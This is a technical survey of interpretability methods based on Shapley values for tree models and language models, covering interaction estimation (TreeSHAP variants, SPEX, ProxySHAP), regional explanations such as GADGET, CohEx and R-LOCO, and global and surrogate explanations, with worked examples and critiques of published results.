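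For a tree, this expected effect is always a polynomial in $p$, and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, finds its average from a few well-chosen values of $p$. With eight values, the result is exact for SHAP values on paths with up to 16 different features and approximate on longer paths. Wettenstein and colleagues tested trees of increasing depth and measured how far the sum of the SHAP values was from the prediction. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32 because it adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, so rounding errors dominate. The new method stayed accurate, and using more than eight values of $p$ brought no improvement.

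The table compares the computation needed to explain one instance. The last column gives the computation for all pairs as a multiple of $TL$, with $M = 100$ and $D = 10$.

| Algorithm | SHAP values | All pairs | All groups of $s$ features | Pairs, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | $TLD^2$ | $TMLD^2$ | Not available | 10,000 |
| GPUTreeShap | $TLD^2$ | $TLD^3$ | Not available | 1,000 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | $TLD$ | $TLDM$ | $TLD\binom{M-1}{s-1}$ | 1,000 |
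| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | $TL$ | $TLD$ | $TLD^{s-1}$ | 10 |

These formulas leave out constant factors, such as the eight values of $p$, and the measured gains are smaller. Wettenstein and colleagues timed 12 XGBoost models on a CPU. Their method computed SHAP values 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP and pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times as fast. For two of the models, TreeSHAP did not finish computing the interactions for 100 instances in ten minutes, while the new method took 13 and 3 seconds. On a GPU, the new method was faster than GPUTreeShap in eight of 11 pairwise tests and slower in three. For three-way interactions, it was 19 to 26 times as fast as TreeSHAP-IQ. By May 2026, XGBoost's developers had accepted the CPU version for the release after 3.2.0.

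All four algorithms use the path-dependent value function. They accurately compute the interaction values it defines, but two trees with identical predictions can still get different values. TreeSHAP-IQ can also compute the interventional form, but this multiplies the amount of computation by the number of reference instances. Muschalik and colleagues recommend using an algorithm designed for that form instead.

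### Sampling for other models

A neural network has no leaves to add up, so an analyst can only query it with some features hidden and work from its outputs. The simplest way to estimate a pair's interaction is to draw a random set of known features and compute the core term of the definition, using four queries. This is wasteful because those four outputs also contain information about other pairs.

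SHAP-IQ (2023) uses every output to estimate every group's interaction. It multiplies each output by a weight and a sign that depend on how many of the group's features were known, then averages the results. Its estimates are noisy. For example, if the outputs are all near 1,000 and the interaction is near 1, the estimate is a small difference between large random sums. KernelSHAP-IQ instead fits the interaction values to the outputs by regression. This is more accurate but needs many queries, because 100 features have 5,050 single and pairwise values to fit.

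In 2024, the benchmark for shapiq, a software library that computes Shapley interactions, covered only datasets with up to 20 features, far fewer than the hundreds of words on a page of text.

### Sparse interactions in long texts

To explain a language model's answer to one prompt, researchers treat the words or sentences of the prompt as features and replace some of them with a placeholder. The value function is a number taken from the model's response, such as a classifier's score for the predicted class. For generated text, it usually measures how likely the model still is to produce its original answer.

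*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) made such explanations possible for inputs of about 1,000 features by assuming that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few small groups of words matter. It writes the value function as a sum of terms, one per group of words. Each term has a fixed size and changes sign each time another word in its group is hidden. This is a Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no inputs, and standard formulas convert its terms into Shapley interactions.

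SPEX finds the large terms without trying every group. It chooses the masks so that the terms collect in a small number of sums. If few terms are large, many sums contain only one of them. SPEX then repeats the queries with certain words switched between hidden and visible, which flips the sign of the large term or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in its group. The pattern of flips identifies the group, just as an error-correcting code identifies a message sent over a noisy line. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, this takes about 26,000 queries for 100 words, which contain 75 million groups of five, and about 38,000 queries for 1,000 words.

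The SPEX paper uses $R^2$ to measure how well each explanation reconstructs the model's output when random words are hidden. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score features one at a time. On short inputs, some methods that list every group of words did about as well as SPEX, but their running time increased sharply as the text grew.

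### Fitting trees to the answers

Tens of thousands of queries take a lot of compute on a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries by making a second assumption, that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three words matter as a group, smaller groups of the same words tend to matter too. They tested this on samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. For each of the strongest terms, they removed one word from the group and checked whether the smaller group was also among the strongest. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were.

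Boosted trees suit this pattern. A tree can represent a three-word interaction only by splitting on one word, then a second, then a third, and the training algorithm chooses each split for its immediate benefit. ProxySPEX therefore queries the language model with random words hidden, trains boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks, and extracts the strongest terms from the trees. On the two tasks, it matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. If a group of words matters but none of its parts do, the first split brings no benefit and the trees may miss the group. Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do worse on functions with such groups.

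Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression that gives each feature one score and sets weak scores to zero. LASSO is a demanding comparison, since SPEX, given the same limited numbers of queries, caught up with it only at the larger budgets. SHAP values can have an $R^2$ below zero on this test, which is worse than always predicting the average. But the test hides about half of the words, while the weighting behind SHAP values gives more weight to sets with nearly all or nearly none of the words hidden. SHAP values therefore score worse partly because the test doesn't match what they are meant to fit.

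*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) improved the step from trees to interactions. Its method, ProxySHAP, also trains boosted trees on masks and outputs. Each leaf requires certain features to be visible and others hidden, and a closed formula gives the leaf's exact contribution to any interaction. For example, a tree that reproduces the three-symptom model has one leaf with value 1 that requires all three symptoms, and the formula gives each pair ½, the same as the Shapley interaction index. The time per interaction grows with the size of the trees, whereas the extraction time in ProxySPEX can grow exponentially with their depth.

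These trees take the mask itself as input, so they don't require averaging over branches. They also avoid the problems of path-dependent values, because the value function depends only on how the analyst hides features in the original model.

The trees only approximate the model, so even their exact interactions only approximate the model's. To correct the difference, ProxySHAP can apply sampling to the trees' errors. These are smaller than the model's outputs, so sampling them produces less noise. The correction reliably helps for single features. For groups of $k$ features, the noise can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of features, and Thies and colleagues found that the correction sometimes made the estimates worse. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

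ProxySHAP was tested with shapiq on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. It had lower error than ProxySPEX when queries were few and than KernelSHAP-IQ when they were many, often by several orders of magnitude. Many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which favours a method based on trees, but the advantage also held for neural networks. A linear model with added interaction terms sometimes did better than ProxySHAP's trees, though it becomes impractical for large inputs. The estimates could be checked against exact values only for inputs of up to 25 features or for models with a special structure, such as trees.

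### Attention heads as features

The features can also be components of the model rather than parts of the input. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The value function was the model's accuracy on a training set of multiple-choice questions on US history when only the chosen heads were active and the other heads in the same layers had their output set to zero.

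They then used the interactions to decide which heads to remove, working separately on three early, three middle and three late layers. On new questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO scores or with the best of 5,000 random choices. A linear score can mislead when two heads do the same job, because removing either one alone has little effect but removing both has a large effect. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the later layers.

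This is better evidence about the model than an explanation of one answer, because the value function covers many questions and the test measured the effect of removing the heads. But the evidence comes from only one model and one school subject, and a head that is unnecessary for history questions may be essential for arithmetic.

### What an interaction between words shows

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words individually give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX finds the interaction between them. Hiding "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative, so the effect of one word depends on the other in this sentence. Finding out whether the model handles double negatives in general would require testing many other sentences.

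Kang and colleagues also examined a wrong answer by GPT-4o mini to an altered version of the trolley problem. The trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two uses of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" lowered the score of the correct answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation, but shows only the words' joint effect on this answer. A direct test would be to replace the trolley with a less famous vehicle and see whether the error disappears.

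For generated answers, the value function measures only how probable the original answer remains when parts of the prompt are hidden, not what the model would write instead. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction found by SPEX was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary, so the answer's probability depended on those sentences together. But a prompt with most of its sentences hidden is unlike ordinary text, and the model's response to it may not reflect how the model processes a complete page.

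Interactions also don't show how the model combines the words. Two networks that respond identically to every masked version of a prompt have identical interactions, even if their internal calculations differ. Telling them apart requires studying those calculations, as mechanistic interpretability does.

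## Dividing the inputs into regions where explanations agree

Clustering puts people with similar SHAP values together. An alternative is to divide the inputs into regions where each feature affects everyone in the same way, and then explain the model separately in each region. These explanations can reveal interactions that clusters of SHAP values miss.

### Opposite effects behind identical SHAP values

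Suppose a model has two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which each take the value 1 or −1 with equal chance, and its output is their product. The average output is 0. It stays 0 when we know only one feature, because the other is equally likely to keep or flip the sign. Whichever feature we learn second is therefore credited with the whole output, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of half the output.

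| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Effect of raising $x_1$ from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2 |

The cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have identical explanations, so no clustering algorithm can separate them using the SHAP matrix. But a higher $x_1$ raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. The algorithm can find only two clusters, one for each output value, and each contains both cases where a higher $x_1$ raises the output and cases where it lowers it.

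SHAP interaction values show that the features interact, but adding them to the matrix doesn't separate the cases either. Both main effects are zero and each interaction entry is half the output, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) still have the same values.

Splitting the data on $x_2$ does separate them, because the output is $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$ and $-x_1$ when $x_2 = -1$. If we recompute the SHAP values using only the instances in a region as reference data, the whole output is attributed to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$.

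### The GADGET algorithm

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduced an algorithm that searches for such splits. GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects) works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the features of interest and the features that the algorithm may split on. The two sets can overlap.
2. The algorithm computes a local effect, such as a SHAP value, for each feature of interest and each instance.
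3. It compares instances that have the same value of a feature and measures how much their local effects vary.
4. It tries every threshold on every split feature and keeps the split that leaves the least variation in the two parts combined.
5. It repeats the search within each part until it meets a stopping rule.

For feature $j$ at the value $x_j$, the variation within a region $A$ is

$$\sum_{i \in A} \left( h_i(x_j) - \bar h_A(x_j) \right)^2$$

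where $h_i(x_j)$ is the local effect for instance $i$ and $\bar h_A(x_j)$ is the average local effect in the region. GADGET adds this up over the values of the feature and over all the features of interest.

In the product example, suppose $x_1$ is the feature of interest and $x_2$ is the split feature. The two cases with $x_1 = 1$ have SHAP values of 0.5 and −0.5, so their squared distances from their average add up to 0.5. The two cases with $x_1 = -1$ add another 0.5. After a split on $x_2$, each region has only one case for each value of $x_1$, so the variation falls from 1 to 0.

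Few instances share exactly the same value of a continuous feature, so the SHAP version of GADGET fits a smooth curve to the dependence plot and measures each instance's vertical distance from it. It searches for splits that reduce these distances.

This makes GADGET respond to interactions rather than to differences between the instances. In the earlier example of a linear model used in a maternity ward and a geriatric ward, clustering the SHAP values gives two groups, but GADGET doesn't split the patients. All patients of the same age have the same SHAP value for age, so there is no variation for a split to reduce.

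GADGET can use other local effects. The partial dependence version draws one curve per instance, showing how the prediction for that instance changes as the feature varies and the other features stay fixed. Another version uses accumulated local effects (ALE), which measure the change in the prediction over a short interval around the instance's value for the feature. ALE avoids many of the unrealistic combinations of feature values that partial dependence creates.

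An analyst using SHAP values has to decide whether to recompute them after each split. If $x_2$ were also a feature of interest in the product example, its original SHAP values would still vary between 0.5 and −0.5 within the region $x_2 = 1$, even though $x_2$ is constant there. Recomputing them with reference data from the region makes them all zero. *GRANITE* (2026), a more general framework for regional explanations, also restricts the reference data to the region.

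### What GADGET guarantees

Herbinger and colleagues proved that, with enough splits, GADGET removes all the variation in the local effects of the features of interest if two conditions hold. The features it splits on must include every feature that interacts with a feature of interest, and the local effect must consist only of the feature's own effect and its interactions, which is true of SHAP values and the two alternatives. The joint effect of the features of interest in each region is then a sum of separate curves, one per feature.

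Removing all the variation in a feature's effect can take a very large number of splits. If a model multiplies age by blood pressure, the effect of age is different at every blood pressure, so each reading would need its own region. In practice, analysts limit the depth of the tree, require a minimum number of instances per region, and stop when a split improves on the current regions much less than the previous split did.

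A rule that stops when a split brings no immediate improvement can miss an interaction completely. Suppose the output is the product of three features that are each 1 or −1. Splitting on $x_2$ alone doesn't make the effect of $x_1$ more consistent, because its direction still depends on $x_3$. If the SHAP values are recomputed after the split, the measured variation even rises, because the share of $x_1$ grows from a third of the output to half. A second split, on $x_3$, would remove all the variation, but the rule would stop before trying it.

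### Experiments with GADGET

The first tests used a function that equals $3x_1 + x_3$ when $x_3$ is above zero and $-3x_1 + x_3$ otherwise. Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 noisy examples of it. The partial dependence plot for $x_1$ was almost flat, because the two slopes cancelled out. GADGET split at $x_3 = -0.003$, which removed 98.6% of the variation in the effect of $x_1$.

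They then increased the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version split on the correct feature in all 30 repetitions. At 0.9, with a neural network, the ALE version always chose $x_3$ for its first split, the SHAP version chose it 97% of the time and the partial dependence version 70%. The SHAP version also made an unnecessary second split in seven repetitions. Both SHAP and partial dependence relied on the network's outputs for combinations of $x_1$ and $x_3$ that were rare or absent in training.

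In another simulation, the slope of $x_1$ depended on up to three other features, which divided the inputs into five regions. For an XGBoost model, GADGET split more than once in 87% of repetitions when it recomputed the SHAP values, compared with 10% when it kept the original values. SHAP divides a three-way component by three, so interactions among more features cause less spread, and recomputing after a split turns a three-way interaction into a pairwise one. For the SHAP version of GADGET, recomputing the values is therefore preferable when there is enough computing time.

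These functions change abruptly at a threshold, which suits an algorithm that splits at thresholds. A smooth interaction, $-2x_1x_2$, was harder. The SHAP version typically needed about five regions to remove 93% of the variation for $x_1$ and 90% for $x_2$.

That test also included a feature that was almost a copy of $x_2$ but did not interact with anything, and GADGET sometimes split on it. To prevent this, Herbinger and colleagues propose a preliminary check. They shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and measure the variation again, many times. A feature stays in the analysis only if its variation with the real outcomes is greater than in 95% of the shuffled runs. With SHAP values, this check always kept the two interacting features and excluded the others. Herbinger and colleagues don't call it a formal statistical test, because it can fail when features are strongly dependent.

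They also applied GADGET to a model of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The model predicted whether the score rated each of 3,373 defendants as high or low risk. GADGET divided the defendants into four regions by age and number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the variation. Predicted risk fell quickly with age among people with few prior crimes, and was low by about 32, but it fell slowly among those with more than four. The differences by ethnicity and gender were largest for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few, which the plots for all defendants did not show. This analysis used partial dependence, and the SHAP version gave similar results. Because the model was trained to imitate the score, the results don't establish how the commercial system works.

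For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, a single split between working and non-working days removed 88% of the variation. Predicted rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and around midday on other days. When Herbinger and colleagues also allowed splits on temperature, the variation in the effect of the hour fell by a further 15%, although the variation in the effect of temperature hardly changed. A feature can therefore be useful for splitting even if its own effect is fairly uniform.

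### CohEx and the properties of a group explanation

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that an explanation of a group can depend on how the model behaves outside that group. Ordinary SHAP values use reference data from the whole population, so the same person can have different SHAP values under two models that agree on everyone in the group but differ elsewhere. Averaging these values over the group doesn't remove the difference.

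Meng and colleagues ask for five properties in a group explanation:

- *Generalizability*: the explanations of individual members are close to the group's explanation.
- *Conciseness*: there are few groups.
- *Disjointness*: the groups occupy separate parts of the input space.
- *Locality*: the explanation depends only on how the model behaves within the group.
- *Stability*: the groups stay similar when the algorithm runs again, and adding one instance to a group hardly changes its explanation.

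CohEx alternates between grouping instances and explaining them. It picks some instances at random as centres and assigns every other instance to the nearest one, using the raw feature values. For each group, it computes SHAP values, or another local explanation, using only the group's members as reference data, and averages the explanations. It then adds or removes centres to make the explanations within each group more alike, and recomputes the explanations for the new groups. When the result stops improving, it restarts from other random centres, and it keeps the best result from all the runs. The groups may not converge, because each regrouping changes the explanations that the next one depends on.

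On the bicycle data, with SHAP values from an XGBoost model, the average squared distance between individual and group explanations was 0.32 with CohEx and 0.48 with the same method without recomputing the explanations. Meng and colleagues tested locality by randomly changing the model's outputs outside each group. This changed the group's explanation by 0.50 with CohEx and by 2.5 to 3.6 with the other methods. The first comparison favours CohEx because CohEx minimises that distance directly. Recomputed SHAP values are also often smaller, since they start from the group's average prediction, and this alone brings them closer together.

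The groups changed between repeated runs on the same bicycle data, with an average adjusted Rand index of only 0.44. REPID, a tree-based predecessor of GADGET, gave identical groups every time.

CohEx also fails on the product example. When all four cases are in one group, their SHAP values have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the group average. Splitting on $x_2$ doubles this to 1, because $x_1$ now has a SHAP value of 1 or −1 in each region. CohEx penalises any variation in SHAP values, even when it comes from a single rule applied to different feature values. The average explanation in each region is also zero for both features, so it wouldn't show the effect of $x_1$ even if CohEx chose this split.

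### Regions based on leaving features out

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object to using SHAP values at all for finding what matters locally. Their example is a model that outputs $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6 \leq 0$ and $x_3 + x_4$ when $x_6 > 0$, with every feature independent and spread evenly from −1 to 1. For an instance with $x_6 \leq 0$, the model doesn't use $x_3$, yet the SHAP value of $x_3$ is $x_3/4$. This is because $x_3$ comes before $x_6$ in half of the feature orders, when there is still a 50% chance that the model will use $x_3$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $3x_1/4$. If $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_3 = 0.8$, the unused feature $x_3$ gets a larger SHAP value (0.20) than $x_1$ (0.15), which the model does use.

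The calculation is correct, and it is a good reason not to read SHAP values as a list of the features in the active rule. But Amoukou and Brunel overstate the result when they say that SHAP gives nonzero values to features that are irrelevant everywhere, because the model does use $x_3$ in the other region. If the features are independent, a feature that the model never uses gets a SHAP value of zero, including in their own formula.

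Their alternative, R-LOCO (regional leave out covariates), measures the importance of feature $j$ by training one model on all the features and another without $j$, then recording the increase in error for each instance. The increases for all the features form a table like the SHAP matrix. R-LOCO clusters the rows of this table and gives every member of a cluster the cluster's average importance scores. It places a new instance in the cluster whose members have the nearest raw feature values. The published formula adds up the distances to the members instead of averaging them, which would favour small clusters.

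The method needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so an analyst can use it without access to the model. However, the scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and a feature with an exact duplicate scores zero because the duplicate supplies the same information.

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three functions with known local rules. For the function above, they compared the two highest-ranked features with the two that the rule used. R-LOCO identified 97% of these features correctly, LIME 53% and SHAP 41%. On a harder function with products of features, R-LOCO identified 67% and SHAP 44%.

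The 41% for SHAP is hard to believe. With $x_6$ excluded, as the paper describes, picking two of the remaining five features at random would be right 40% of the time. The exact SHAP values are three-quarters of each used feature and a quarter of each unused one, so ranking by size should be right about 80% of the time. R-LOCO would still score higher, but by much less.

On two real datasets, Amoukou and Brunel set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much an XGBoost model's performance fell. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO was best at finding the features that lowered performance most when set to zero, and clustering SHAP values did no better than using them individually. On the California housing data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but a method that looks for regions where several explanation methods agree was slightly better for the features ranked below them.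 The test suits R-LOCO because R-LOCO also defines importance as a loss of accuracy.

R-LOCO has the same problem with products as SHAP. In the example with values of 1 and −1, leaving out either feature makes the best prediction 0, so all four cases get the same scores. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge this for a similar function, $x_2$ multiplied by the sign of $x_1$, and propose extending each row with the signed change in the prediction. This doesn't separate the two rules, although they say it does. The output is $a$ both when $x_1$ is negative and $x_2 = -a$ and when $x_1$ is positive and $x_2 = a$. The extended rows are identical in the two cases, even though raising $x_2$ has opposite effects.

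### Regions compared with clusters

| Method | How a person joins a group | Does placing a new person require SHAP values? | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on SHAP values | Nearest centre among the explanations | Yes | Similar credit for each feature |
| GADGET | Thresholds on a few features | No | Similar effects for the features of interest |
| CohEx | Nearest centre among the raw feature values | No | Similar local explanations |
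| R-LOCO | Similar importance scores, then distance in raw features for new people | No | Similar importance, without direction |

GADGET's regions are the easiest to describe, because a short rule such as "over 32, with more than four prior crimes" defines exactly who belongs. CohEx's rule is also exact, but it is hard to put into words because the distance to a centre involves every feature. An analyst can train a decision tree to predict which SHAP cluster each person belongs to, as Amoukou and Brunel do for R-LOCO. The tree gives approximate rules, and the analyst should report how often they assign people to the wrong cluster.

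Such a tree can also place new people in groups without computing their SHAP values, but it makes the same errors on them. The SHAP-based version of GADGET needs SHAP values to find its regions, but only the thresholds to place new people in them. Placing people without SHAP values is most useful when the values are slow to compute or when staff have to apply the groups by hand.

Members of a tight SHAP cluster get similar credit for each feature, so one explanation of that credit fits them all. But changing a feature can still affect them in opposite ways, as in the product example. GADGET splits the inputs to make these effects similar within each region. In the original fever-and-cough model, a split on cough gives one region where a fever adds 80 points for every patient and another where it adds nothing. If effects still vary within the regions, the share of the variation that the splits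 removed shows how far the regional curves can be trusted.

GADGET's regions have another advantage when the analyst recomputes interventional SHAP values, which involves combining feature values from different members of a region, such as one member's age with another's blood pressure. GADGET limits each feature separately, so these combinations always stay inside the region, although they may be unrealistic. CohEx's regions can have slanted boundaries, so a combination may fall outside the region, and the explanation can then still depend on the model's behaviour there.

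Two patients in the same GADGET region can have opposite SHAP values for age because one is old and the other young, so a region doesn't group people by the reasons for their predictions. A clinician who wants to know which patients are at risk because of their age would still need individual explanations or clusters of those explanations.

*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) instead learns a region of inputs together with a set of outputs, so that inputs inside the region very probably give an output in that set and inputs outside it very probably do not. This describes which predictions to expect in the region, but a feature could still raise the output for some inputs there and lower it for others.

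## Comparison with accounts of the whole model

Clusters and interaction values start from explanations of particular instances, whereas a whole-model account describes how the model behaves on every input, including inputs nobody has explained yet.

In *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of his online textbook, Christoph Molnar distinguishes three levels of understanding a model. At the *holistic* level, a person understands the entire model at once. At the *modular* level, they understand one part at a time, such as a weight in a linear model or a split in a tree. At the *local* level, they understand one prediction or the predictions for a group. Molnar says a group's predictions can be explained either by applying a global method to the group as if it were the whole dataset, or by explaining each prediction separately and combining the results. GADGET uses the first approach and supervised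 clustering uses the second.

Molnar credits the holistic level to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which calls it simulatability. Lipton suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) treats the holistic level and simulatability as the same, but a model can satisfy one without the other. A linear model with five features passes Lipton's test, because anyone can multiply five feature values by five weights and add up the results. Molnar doubts that anyone can picture such a model whole, because its surface lies in more than three dimensions.

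Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the amount of computation needed for one prediction. A full decision tree of depth 10 has 1,023 splits, but each prediction passes through only 10 of them. An ensemble of 1,000 such trees has about a million splits and uses 10,000 for each prediction, so a person could follow neither the whole model nor a single prediction. For Lipton, no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a linear model with thousands of weights can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

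Many methods labelled "global" do not account for the whole model. *Methods Overview*, from a newer version of Molnar's book, describes global methods applied after training as focusing on datasets. Hiabu and colleagues distinguish more sharply between "single-value global" explanations, which give each feature one number, and "global" explanations, which give each set of features its own function, as a functional decomposition does. Only the second kind can determine the model's output for a new input.

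### Importance scores and partial dependence plots

Ian Covert and colleagues introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) in 2020. It is a single-value method that measures how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy. Its value function is the fall in average prediction error when the features in $S$ become known, and the Shapley formula divides the total fall among the features.

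Suppose the fever-and-cough model is always right and we measure squared error. Predicting the average of 20 for everyone gives an average error of 1,200. If we know only whether each patient has a fever, the best predictions are 40 for those who do and 0 for those who don't, which lowers the error by 400. Learning about the cough then removes the remaining 800. Averaging each symptom's reductions over the two possible orders gives it a SAGE value of 600. In the model that adds 40 points per symptom, each symptom gets 400.

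SAGE therefore distinguishes two models whose bar charts of average SHAP magnitude are identical. But it doesn't show that an interaction causes the difference, because an additive model with about 49 points per symptom would also give each symptom a SAGE value of 600.

SAGE has the advantage of using the true outcomes. If a model relies on a feature that is pure noise, the feature changes the predictions and gets nonzero SHAP values, but it increases the error, so its SAGE value is negative. Clusters of ordinary SHAP values can't show that the feature increases the error. Lundberg and colleagues applied a similar idea to individual predictions by explaining a model's loss instead of its output, and used it to find which features were degrading a hospital model that predicted how long procedures would take.

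A partial dependence plot gives each feature a curve of average outputs instead of a single number. In the original fever-and-cough model, the average output is 0 without a fever and 40 with one. In the additive model, the averages are 20 and 60. Both curves rise by 40, so their shape doesn't show that the first model responds only to fever and cough together.

A plot of two features shows more, because it equals the constant plus both single-feature components and the pair component, as Hiabu and colleagues prove. For fever and cough, that sum is the complete model. With 10 features there are 45 such plots, and none isolates a three-way interaction.

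Partial dependence shows how the model's average output changes as a feature's value changes, including at values missing from the sample, which clusters don't cover. Clusters show which contributions occur together in the same person, information that averaging removes.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate makes a prediction for any input, and analysts judge it by its fidelity, usually the share of new instances on which it agrees with the original model. A single decision tree often has to be deep to reach high fidelity, which makes it hard to understand.

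*Explaining Random Forest and XGBoost with Shallow Decision Trees* (Pensa, Crombach and colleagues, *Machine Learning*, 2025) uses SHAP values to build several small trees instead. The method co-clusters the SHAP matrix, grouping its rows and columns at the same time, and trains one tree per group of instances. The paper reports competitive fidelity and better comprehensibility than recent alternatives for both random forests and XGBoost.

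Their conference paper, *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost* (2025), gives the steps for XGBoost:

1. For each instance and feature, take the largest absolute SHAP value across the possible classes. Divide it by the largest such value for that instance, so that every row has a maximum of 1.
2. Co-cluster the resulting table.
3. For each group of instances, keep the features whose average score is at least the average of their feature group.
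4. Train a decision tree on those instances and features to predict the class that the original model predicts.

The second step looks for groupings in which the features and instances are closely linked. Suppose there are two groups of each. The first feature group has 40% of all the credit in the table in the first instance group and 10% in the second, and the other feature group has the reverse. Two units of credit drawn at random come from different instance groups 50% of the time, but only 32% of the time if both come from the same feature group. The proportional fall, 36%, is Goodman and Kruskal's τ. The algorithm maximises the absolute fall, here 18 percentage points, and finds the number of groups itself. Because the result depends on the starting point, Pensa and colleagues run it 30 times and keep the best result.

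The first step discards the direction of each contribution. In the fever-and-cough matrix, the patient with both symptoms has SHAP values of (30, 30) and the patient with neither has (−10, −10), but both rows become (1, 1), so the two patients fall into the same group. The tree has to separate them by their raw features.

To explain a new prediction about a person, an analyst computes that person's SHAP values, finds the closest group and follows that group's tree. If the tree disagrees with the original model, the method returns the SHAP values instead.

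Pensa and colleagues compared this with two other surrogates on 20 datasets. XGBTA builds a single tree from the rules in an XGBoost model. MaSDT divides the training data into small clusters and trains a shallow tree on each. The averages below come from their results for each dataset.

| | Co-clustered trees | XGBTA | MaSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fidelity | 91.1% | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| Datasets with the highest fidelity, including ties | 11 | 8 | 5 |
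| Average splits per prediction | 2.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Average number of trees | 4.1 | 1 | 7.25 |

The co-clustered trees had much shorter paths than XGBTA and similar fidelity. On the largest dataset they took 17 minutes, while XGBTA took more than 53 hours. Their advantage in fidelity was statistically significant only against MaSDT.

The path length doesn't include the work of choosing a tree, which requires the person's SHAP values and therefore the original model. Nobody could do this on paper, so the surrogate as a whole fails Lipton's test even though each tree might pass it. On the hepatitis C data, MaSDT agreed with XGBoost 93.8% of the time after an average of only half a split. The path length doesn't show whether the choice among its 20 trees had already sorted the patients or one class was so common that hardly any sorting was necessary.

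Fidelity also varied a lot. On the heart disease data, the co-clustered trees disagreed with XGBoost for 38% of the test patients. Because the test patients came from the same datasets as the training patients, the results don't show how well the trees match XGBoost on unusual inputs.

### Models built to be readable

Another option is to train a model that people can read directly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts such models by Lipton's categories. It treats small decision trees and short mathematical formulas as candidates for simulatability. It places generalized additive models under *decomposability*, Lipton's term for when each part of a model has an intuitive explanation.

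A generalized additive model with pairwise terms has the form

$$f(x) = g\Big(b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)\Big)$$

where $g$ converts the sum to the final scale, such as a probability. This is a functional decomposition that stops at pairs. The analyst doesn't need to estimate the components from samples, because they are the model.

In *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025) build a neural network with the same structure. For each pair of features, the network calculates a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The calculation ends with a "hard sigmoid", which is 0 for inputs below −1, 1 for inputs above 1, and a straight line in between:

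$$\sigma(z) = \max\left(0, \min\left(1, \tfrac{1+z}{2}\right)\right)$$

One such unit can reproduce the fever-and-cough model. If $F$ and $C$ are 1 when the symptom is present and 0 otherwise, the unit is $80\,\sigma(2F + 2C - 3)$. With both symptoms, $z$ is 1 and the output is 80. With one symptom or none, $z$ is −1 or less and the output is 0.

On a dataset of French motor insurance claims, the network predicted claim frequency more accurately than classical models and several recent neural networks. This result comes from only one dataset, but it shows that a model limited to pairs can compete with less restricted ones.

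The limit also makes SHAP values quick to compute for the output before the final conversion $g$. When features are added in a given order, each feature gets its own component and its full pair component with every earlier feature. In the reversed order, it gets its own component again and its pair components with the features that came later in the first order. The average is its own component plus half of each of its pair components, which is exactly its SHAP value. With 10 features, this takes 20 evaluations of the value function instead of 1,024.

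A readable model doesn't explain how a different model makes its predictions. For example, if a hospital already uses boosted trees with three-way interactions, an additive model trained on the same patients doesn't show how those trees behave. The hospital would have to replace the trees with the additive model or treat the additive model as a surrogate for them.

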